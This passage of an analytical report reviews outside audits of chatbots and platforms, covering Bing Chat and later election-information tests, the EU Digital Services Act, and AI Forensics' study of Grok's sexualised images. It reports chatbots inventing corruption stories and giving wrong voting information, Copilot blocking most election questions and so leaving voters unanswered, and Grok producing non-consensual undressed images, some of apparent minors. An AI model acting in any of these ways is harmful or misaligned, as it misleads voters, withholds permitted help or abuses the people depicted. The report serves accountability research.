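AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics read the language figures as a sign that the chatbot struggled outside English, and single out its low accuracy in French, but their own counts don't support this for French. The researchers asked questions in French only about Switzerland, where the chatbot did badly in general. Subtracting the French answers from the Swiss total leaves 421 answers in German and English, of which 69 (16%) were accurate, compared with 19% in French. The error rate was also higher in German and English, at 37% against 24%. The Swiss elections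 seem to have been the harder subject, perhaps because each canton has its own candidates. English may have had an advantage over German, but confirming this would require comparing the two languages on the same questions about the same election.

Under the coding rules, a correct answer that came with a warning to check for updates counted as evasive, so the 30% accuracy rate is lower than the share of answers that were correct. The error rate doesn't have this problem, because any answer with a factual error counted as an error, with or without a warning.

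A bigger concern is that most answers had only one coder, with a second consulted only when the first could not decide. All thirteen coders worked for the organisations running the study. Without two independent readings of the same answers, nobody can calculate how often the coders would have disagreed. Deciding whether an answer is misleading or incomplete takes much more judgement than identifying a wrong election date. The two organisations did publish their prompts and labels, so outsiders can recheck them.

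The overall error rate also depends on the mix of questions. Experts wrote the prompts, and nobody knows how often real voters typed anything similar into Bing Chat. The CAPTCHAs then shortened the list, and repetition gave some questions much more weight than others. Nine questions account for 372 of the coded answers. One of these, with 85 answers, asked who was "going to be elected" to the Swiss government, which calls for a prediction. So the 31% describes this set of questions and isn't an estimate of how often voters received false information.

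Repetition was nonetheless one of the design's best features. The 2020 YouTube test could not separate personalisation from random variation because nobody had reloaded the page to see how much the list changed by chance. In the Bing Chat test, the researchers removed the user's history and repeated the same questions. They asked thirteen times in German which candidates were running in Hesse. On 21 August the chatbot named outdated candidates for two parties, on 24 August it got the list right, and a week later it was wrong again, so a voter who got one correct answer had no reason to trust the next. In total it was right about one time in five, although the correct information was available throughout.

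The claim that answers did not improve as the elections approached is weaker, because the chart supporting it covers only 21 August to 11 September. It ends almost four weeks before the German elections and nearly six weeks before the Swiss one.

### Microsoft's reply

AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the problem prompts before publishing interim results in early October 2023. Microsoft replied that it had made "significant improvements", that the chatbot now based its responses on the top search results, and that it had corrected some of the answers. It also recommended the "Precise" style for more exact answers.

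The advice is reasonable up to a point. The researchers tested only the Balanced style, so their figures can't show whether Precise was better. But Microsoft had made Balanced the default and most people probably didn't change it, so it was the right setting for studying what ordinary voters would see. If Precise was more reliable on elections, Microsoft could have switched to it automatically for election questions.

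Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's director, accused Microsoft of correcting only the answers it had been shown. To check this, the researchers reran the six prompts by hand, at least twice each, along with 14 that Microsoft had never seen. Better answers to only the first six would have meant that Microsoft had patched examples without fixing the system. But the researchers report only individual cases from this retest, with no score for either group.

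The results were mixed. The chatbot now gave correct poll figures for Bavaria in two answers, after doing so in only 3 of 12 earlier attempts. At that earlier rate, two correct answers in a row would occur by chance about one time in sixteen. It also described the leaflet scandal correctly, having earlier claimed that the leaflet was about Covid-19 vaccination. Before the elections it had recommended four Telegram channels for Swiss election news, three of them extremist or leaning towards extremism, and now it refused to recommend any. But it still muddled Swiss candidates and cantons, and in two of three runs it made up corruption stories, including one about a politician's supposed conflict of interest as an airline director. It repeatedly cited, among other sources, AlgorithmWatch's own press release about Bing Chat's errors.

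The summary's verdict that "little had changed" is too harsh, as is the phrase "little progress" in the press release, Helming's *Microsoft‘s Bing Chat*. Three of the six reported problems had improved, at least in a handful of runs, though the most harmful one had not. After the final report came out in December, Microsoft advised people to use their "best judgment" and check the linked sources, according to WIRED's *Microsoft’s AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies*. But the links often led to reputable sites whose facts the chatbot had got wrong, so a reader who recognized the source and didn't click would have been falsely reassured. The European Commission later cited the study in its draft guidelines on protecting elections.

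### Later tests and the API objection

The 2023 error rate describes an early product that Microsoft has since changed many times. AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots again in 2024, before state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg, with CASM Technology as its technical partner. Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, reported on the first 107,021 answers, from Copilot, Google's Gemini and two of OpenAI's models. By the end of September, the collection had grown to 598,717 answers, a hundred times the size of the 2023 collection.

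AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* estimates that only 5–10% of the answers Copilot gave had clear factual errors, compared with half of the non-evasive answers in 2023. The gap is large, but it isn't a precise measure of progress because the questions and the coding were different. Microsoft had also made Copilot refuse far more often. It blocked about 35% of the election questions in August and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch reported its findings. Refusing easily reduces errors but leaves voters without an answer. The blocks also worked much less well for questions about parties and candidates, some of which got through 98% of the time.

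Google's technical restrictions kept the researchers from automating the Gemini chatbot, so they sent their questions through its API. Google objected that people normally use Gemini through its app or website, where the company said it could not reproduce the bad answers. Meta had made the same objection to *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, an American test by Proof News that used a model Meta offered to developers.

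Google was largely right. Between 45% and 60% of Gemini's answers through the API were inaccurate, but AlgorithmWatch found that the browser version blocked election questions so effectively that ordinary users should not have seen them. A company can add instructions and filters to its website that don't apply to API requests, so the API results aren't evidence of what voters saw on Google's own site. They still matter to anyone who uses an app another company has built on Gemini, and AlgorithmWatch fairly asked why Google had not put the same safeguards on the API.

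Other groups later ran similar tests. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* examined six chatbots before Germany's 2025 federal election. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest of these tests, a study of seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner 2026), the announcement by the nonprofit's founder, covers more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave wrong or outdated answers to these questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

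The prompts came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people search for. That improves on the expert-written prompts of 2023, although people may phrase things differently when they talk to a chatbot. The 13.9% can't be compared with the 31% from 2023 to show a trend, since it covers other services and only practical questions about voting. But it does show that much newer models still got some of the basics wrong. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a *Washington Post* test from the same month, reports a similar failure, in which ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist.

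NPR reported on the seven-service study on 2 November in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' responses. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

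This is a better reply than AlgorithmWatch could give about Gemini, whose two versions clearly differed. But the comparison was internal, and its value depends on how many questions it included and whether they were the ones Claude got wrong. In 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics avoided the dispute by using the page that voters used. They lost three quarters of their prompts by doing so, but Microsoft could only argue that people should have picked another setting. A large API study could get much of the same benefit by also putting a random sample of its questions to the public website and publishing both sets of answers.

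## Outside auditing and the EU's Digital Services Act, 2023 to 2026

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest services in late August 2023, three months after Agosti published his closing essay. It requires those companies to look for harms their services may cause and report what they find, though Agosti had argued for seven years that nobody should rely on such reports.

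Agosti's main reason is that platforms don't have the right incentives to "mark their own homework". He writes that some well-meaning people work inside them, but that the platforms find ways to avoid accountability when the rules get stricter. He also distrusts the data they hand out. In his experience, researchers who relied on it ended up analysing how people behave on a platform, which he calls "a way to study people, and not platforms". A list of likes and shares, for example, contains nothing about the posts that the software ranked too low for anyone to see. He preferred data taken from the screen because the company couldn't filter it first.

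The argument about incentives is plausible but general, because a company with a motive to play down a harm may still report it honestly. The DSA has since made it possible to test the argument by comparing a company's self-assessment with outside evidence about the same product.

### Courts, newspapers and delivery riders

Agosti's team first tried to use its evidence in legal cases. After the lawyer Alessandro Polidoro joined in 2021, the team argued that Pornhub's profiling of visitors broke Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The argument was ambitious because a court would have to accept that recommending a video affects someone that seriously. Agosti called the two years of litigation "inconclusive", and the Pornhub action was still under way when he handed it over in 2023.

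His work on delivery apps has a clearer outcome. These apps are hard to audit because they run on phones and, as Agosti notes, researchers can't imitate a rider with a sock puppet. In 2019 he and the lawyer Stefano Rossetti drew up a questionnaire asking riders which violations they had experienced, and the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia helped find respondents. The answers guided the reverse engineering (working out what an app does from its code and the data it sends). In October 2023 the European Trade Union Institute published the resulting report on Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery service Glovo.

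In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €5 million for misusing riders' personal data. The authority did its own investigation, so Agosti's group can't take sole credit. Still, the fine qualifies his view that legal action is too slow, because a regulator with inspection powers got further than his team had by litigating. The Reverse Engineering Task Force has since become Reversing Works, which CPDP's conference biography, *Claudio Agosti*, lists among his affiliations.

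By 2023 Agosti trusted press coverage most as a way to put pressure on platforms, because TikTok had responded to newspapers within weeks. He wrote that AI Forensics would still supply evidence to people who brought lawsuits, but regulators became the main users of its work.

### What the DSA requires

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five articles matter most for auditing:

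- *Risk assessment (Article 34)*: at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on its risks, the company must assess its systemic risks. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being.
- *Mitigation (Article 35)*: the company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, for instance by changing its design, moderation or recommender system.
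- *Independent audit (Article 37)*: once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has met its duties. The company chooses the firm and pays it, but the fee may not depend on the result.
- *A feed without profiling (Article 38)*: each recommender system must have at least one option that doesn't use a profile of the user.
- *Data access (Article 40)*: researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request internal data. A wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on the platform.

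Article 38 lets users switch off profiling but not supply their own ranking, so it falls well short of algorithmic sovereignty. It does help auditors, who can compare a platform's personalised feed with its feed without profiling. In the Italian election study, Hargreaves and his colleagues had to calculate their own baseline.

The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, dated 3 December 2026, the Commission accuses Meta of failing to properly assess the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It adds that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

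The five articles give adversarial audits no special status, but the Commission can use what others have found. Faddoul, the director of AI Forensics, told Ströbele Romero in *We can have retaliation against us* that the organisation usually investigates on its own initiative and then informs regulators. Sometimes regulators come to it with a specific request, which may or may not be paid.

AI Forensics also tried to influence the rules. In 2023 it sent the Commission feedback on the planned regulation on data access and, with AlgorithmWatch, on the planned regulation on commissioned audits. AI Forensics wrote that it used official data access only occasionally and kept investing in its own collection tools. Its requests became more specific after the Grok scandal of January 2026, when it asked the Commission to make AI companies jointly responsible for the risks of models embedded in a large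 platform, and to explain how the DSA and the EU's AI Act interact.

### From Bing Chat to Amazon's bookshop

The Bing Chat study was an early test of whether the Commission would respond to outside audits. The Commission cited it in the draft election guidelines and told AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics that it considered their findings "highly relevant to the DSA" and might take further action. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) confirms that the Commission later issued guidelines, which advise companies on how to reduce election risks. The citation shows that officials had read the study, but not that it changed their advice.

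In a December 2023 study, AI Forensics and the research company CheckFirst examined search results in Amazon's French and Belgian bookshops and mapped recommendations covering about 60,000 books. They reported problematic search results, recommendations of sexually explicit books, and "book bubbles", groups of titles whose recommendations kept leading shoppers back to the same group. They presented the results to the Commission's digital department and to Arcom, the French media regulator. The bubbles are the hardest finding to interpret. If Amazon recommends what earlier customers bought together, readers with narrow tastes would produce such groups even if nobody at Amazon intended them. Article 34 covers harmful effects whether or not they are intended, but the remedy may depend on the cause.

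In January 2025 AI Forensics reported that Meta had approved more than 3,000 pornographic advertisements. When its researchers uploaded some of the same images as ordinary posts, Facebook and Instagram removed them. Meta could therefore recognise the images, and the difference had to lie in how it treated paying advertisers. The researchers couldn't tell whether Meta had deliberately exempted advertisers or had never connected its filter to the advertising system.

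In other cases, enforcement comes long after a study, and any link between them is hard to trace. AI Forensics contributed to a 2023 investigation, led by Amnesty International, which found that TikTok's recommendations could draw young users towards videos about self-harm and suicide. Three years later, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* its preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA through the feed's "rabbit hole effect". The subject is the same, but that alone doesn't establish that the study led to the finding.

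### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which has the same owner as the social network X. In late 2025, X users began replying to other people's photos, asking Grok to undress the person shown. Grok posted the altered picture publicly under the original.

On 2 January 2026 Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images it had generated, all from 25 December to 1 January. Google's Gemini model then classified the images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud 2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal attire such as underwear or bikinis, and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. About 400 images (2%) showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some in transparent clothes. The sample also contained Nazi and Islamic State propaganda.

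Bouchaud says the percentages apply only to the collected data. A manual check of 100 images matched Gemini's overall figures, but with a sample that small, a share of about half has a margin of error of ten percentage points. The study didn't measure how many of the people shown had consented. Nearly all replies that mentioned Grok were to somebody else's post, but most of those replies didn't request images.

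AI Forensics was less careful in the policy brief that followed, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The brief describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, although the study had put the share at a quarter or more. It also changes "18 years old or younger" to "under 18", which counts some apparent adults as children. These errors don't alter the main finding, but they would give X an easy way to attack the evidence.

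Other investigations produced similar evidence. The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, 23,000 of them probably showing minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) takes the figure of 23,000 from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit.

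Regulators were looking at Grok before AI Forensics published anything about it. The Commission had questioned X about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after two members of parliament raised the alarm, and the AI Forensics study came out three days later. The Record's *EU launches formal investigation into X and Grok over sexual images* describes further investigations in Britain and California. AI Forensics says it was the first to publish large-scale figures, but it was one of several groups pressing for action.

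On 26 January the Commission opened its formal case. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the case mainly examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so. At the same time, the Commission widened its 2023 investigation of X's recommender system. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that X can offer commitments to settle the matter. By 3 December 2026 the Commission had not announced a decision.

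The case provides the comparison that was missing from Agosti's argument. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and judged the controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way, though X might reply that Grok is a separate product. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, X will have left one of its biggest risks out of its own risk assessments. That would strongly support Agosti's argument, though X is only one company and is unusually combative.

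The scandal also supports what Agosti wrote about speed. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, four days after the study, and by 13–14 January fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire. The Commission's formal case, by contrast, has lasted more than ten months. Its earlier case against X took two years to reach a fine, as long as the litigation that Agosti had found too slow. But several governments also threatened X in the same fortnight, so the press didn't produce the January changes alone. The changes were also incomplete, since AI Forensics found that the separate Grok app could still make sexualised images on 20 January.

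### What outsiders can't see

The drop in January shows the main limit of outside auditing, which is that a new filter and a different set of users can produce the same figure. AI Forensics inferred that X had added some safeguards. But X had just restricted the tool to subscribers, who had previously made only 22% of the images, so its users had changed too. X announced its block on undressing real people only on 15 January, after the measurement. An engineer at X could have checked the logs to see how many requests the system had refused.

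Internal teams can also run experiments on a live system by changing one setting for a random group of users and measuring the effect. Commissioned auditors can demand internal documents and question staff. Screenshots collected from outside cannot provide the same evidence, and outside samples are often small or self-selected, as they were in Agosti's early work. Such samples can still be useful, because a few examples are enough to prove that a system produces something illegal. Estimating how often it does so, or finding out why, takes much better data.

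More access doesn't guarantee a better judgement either. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly because its public archive of advertisements was hard to use. X had cited the conclusions of its independent audit in its defence. *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* (Jackson and Szóka, 2026) explains that users had to know an advertiser's account name before they could search, and that the downloaded files repeated some entries up to 57 times. Anyone who tried the archive could find these problems without seeing internal documents.

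The fine also concerned the objection companies raise most often, that scraping breaks their terms of service. X's terms forbid scraping without prior written consent. X said it would let qualified researchers scrape if they first obtained a separate agreement, and warned that careless access could expose deleted posts or help hostile governments. The privacy concern is reasonable, and Facebook Tracking Exposed had raised a similar one by copying posts by people who had never opted in.

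The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) nevertheless rejects the ban. Researchers can collect public data without X's help, so making them wait for permission is an undue delay under Article 40(12). X had never advertised the exception and confirmed that nobody had asked for it. The decision protects only researchers who meet the DSA's conditions, which include independence from commercial interests, openness about funding and the ability to keep data secure. It also covers only publicly accessible data, so it leaves open whether a platform may forbid sock puppets, whose personalised feeds are visible only to the account.

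X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). If X wins on this point, the auditors will lose their clearest legal backing so far.

### Retaliation and money

AI Forensics had supplied evidence for the case that led to the EU's €120m fine on X, and the file's release made its name public. Faddoul blames the US Justice Department for the leak. But Jahangir and Hendrix report in *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* (2026) that the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision by subpoena and published it in January 2026. Elon Musk, X's owner, had already threatened a response "against the individuals who took this action against me". Two weeks after his threat, the US government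 announced visa restrictions on a former European commissioner and four disinformation researchers.

The committee's Republicans say they are defending American speech from foreign censors, and object that the Commission wants X to give data to "pro-censorship pseudoscientists". Jackson and Szóka reply that this part of the fine concerned access to data, not the content of posts, and that X sells the same public data to paying customers. Publishing names can harm people who help regulators. *Privacy concerns after US report exposes EU officials and NGO staff* describes a congressional report that left the names of nonprofit staff visible but blacked out those of technology company employees. At least one person named in the report was reconsidering travel to the United States.

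Faddoul says AI Forensics bears the legal risk alone, with no help from the Commission. He wants a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for research in the public interest. It would need limits, since anyone can claim that their scraping is research. The conditions in Article 40 would be a sensible starting point because they already require researchers to disclose their funding and protect the data.

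AI Forensics' own funding is a separate difficulty. In 2023, 82% of its money came from foundations and other grants and 18% from contracts, and a change of plans by its largest funder severely strained its budget. The Grok study names the Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Limelight as core funders. The Bright Initiative, a programme of the web-scraping company Bright Data, has supported AI Forensics' data collection but isn't among the partners on its website. Bright Data has a commercial interest in keeping scraping legal, so this support should be listed too.

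None of these funders is a platform under audit, which is an advantage over the firms that Article 37 requires platforms to hire. But a nonprofit that depends on grants and press attention has a reason to prefer alarming results. The usual safeguard is to publish the data and the method so that others can repeat the work, which is harder when the data consist of images that nobody should share. Faddoul would like the EU to offer shorter and more flexible grants, because typical EU research projects last three years and need ten or more partners. AI Forensics would then need less foundation money, but it would depend more on the authorities whose cases it helps to build.
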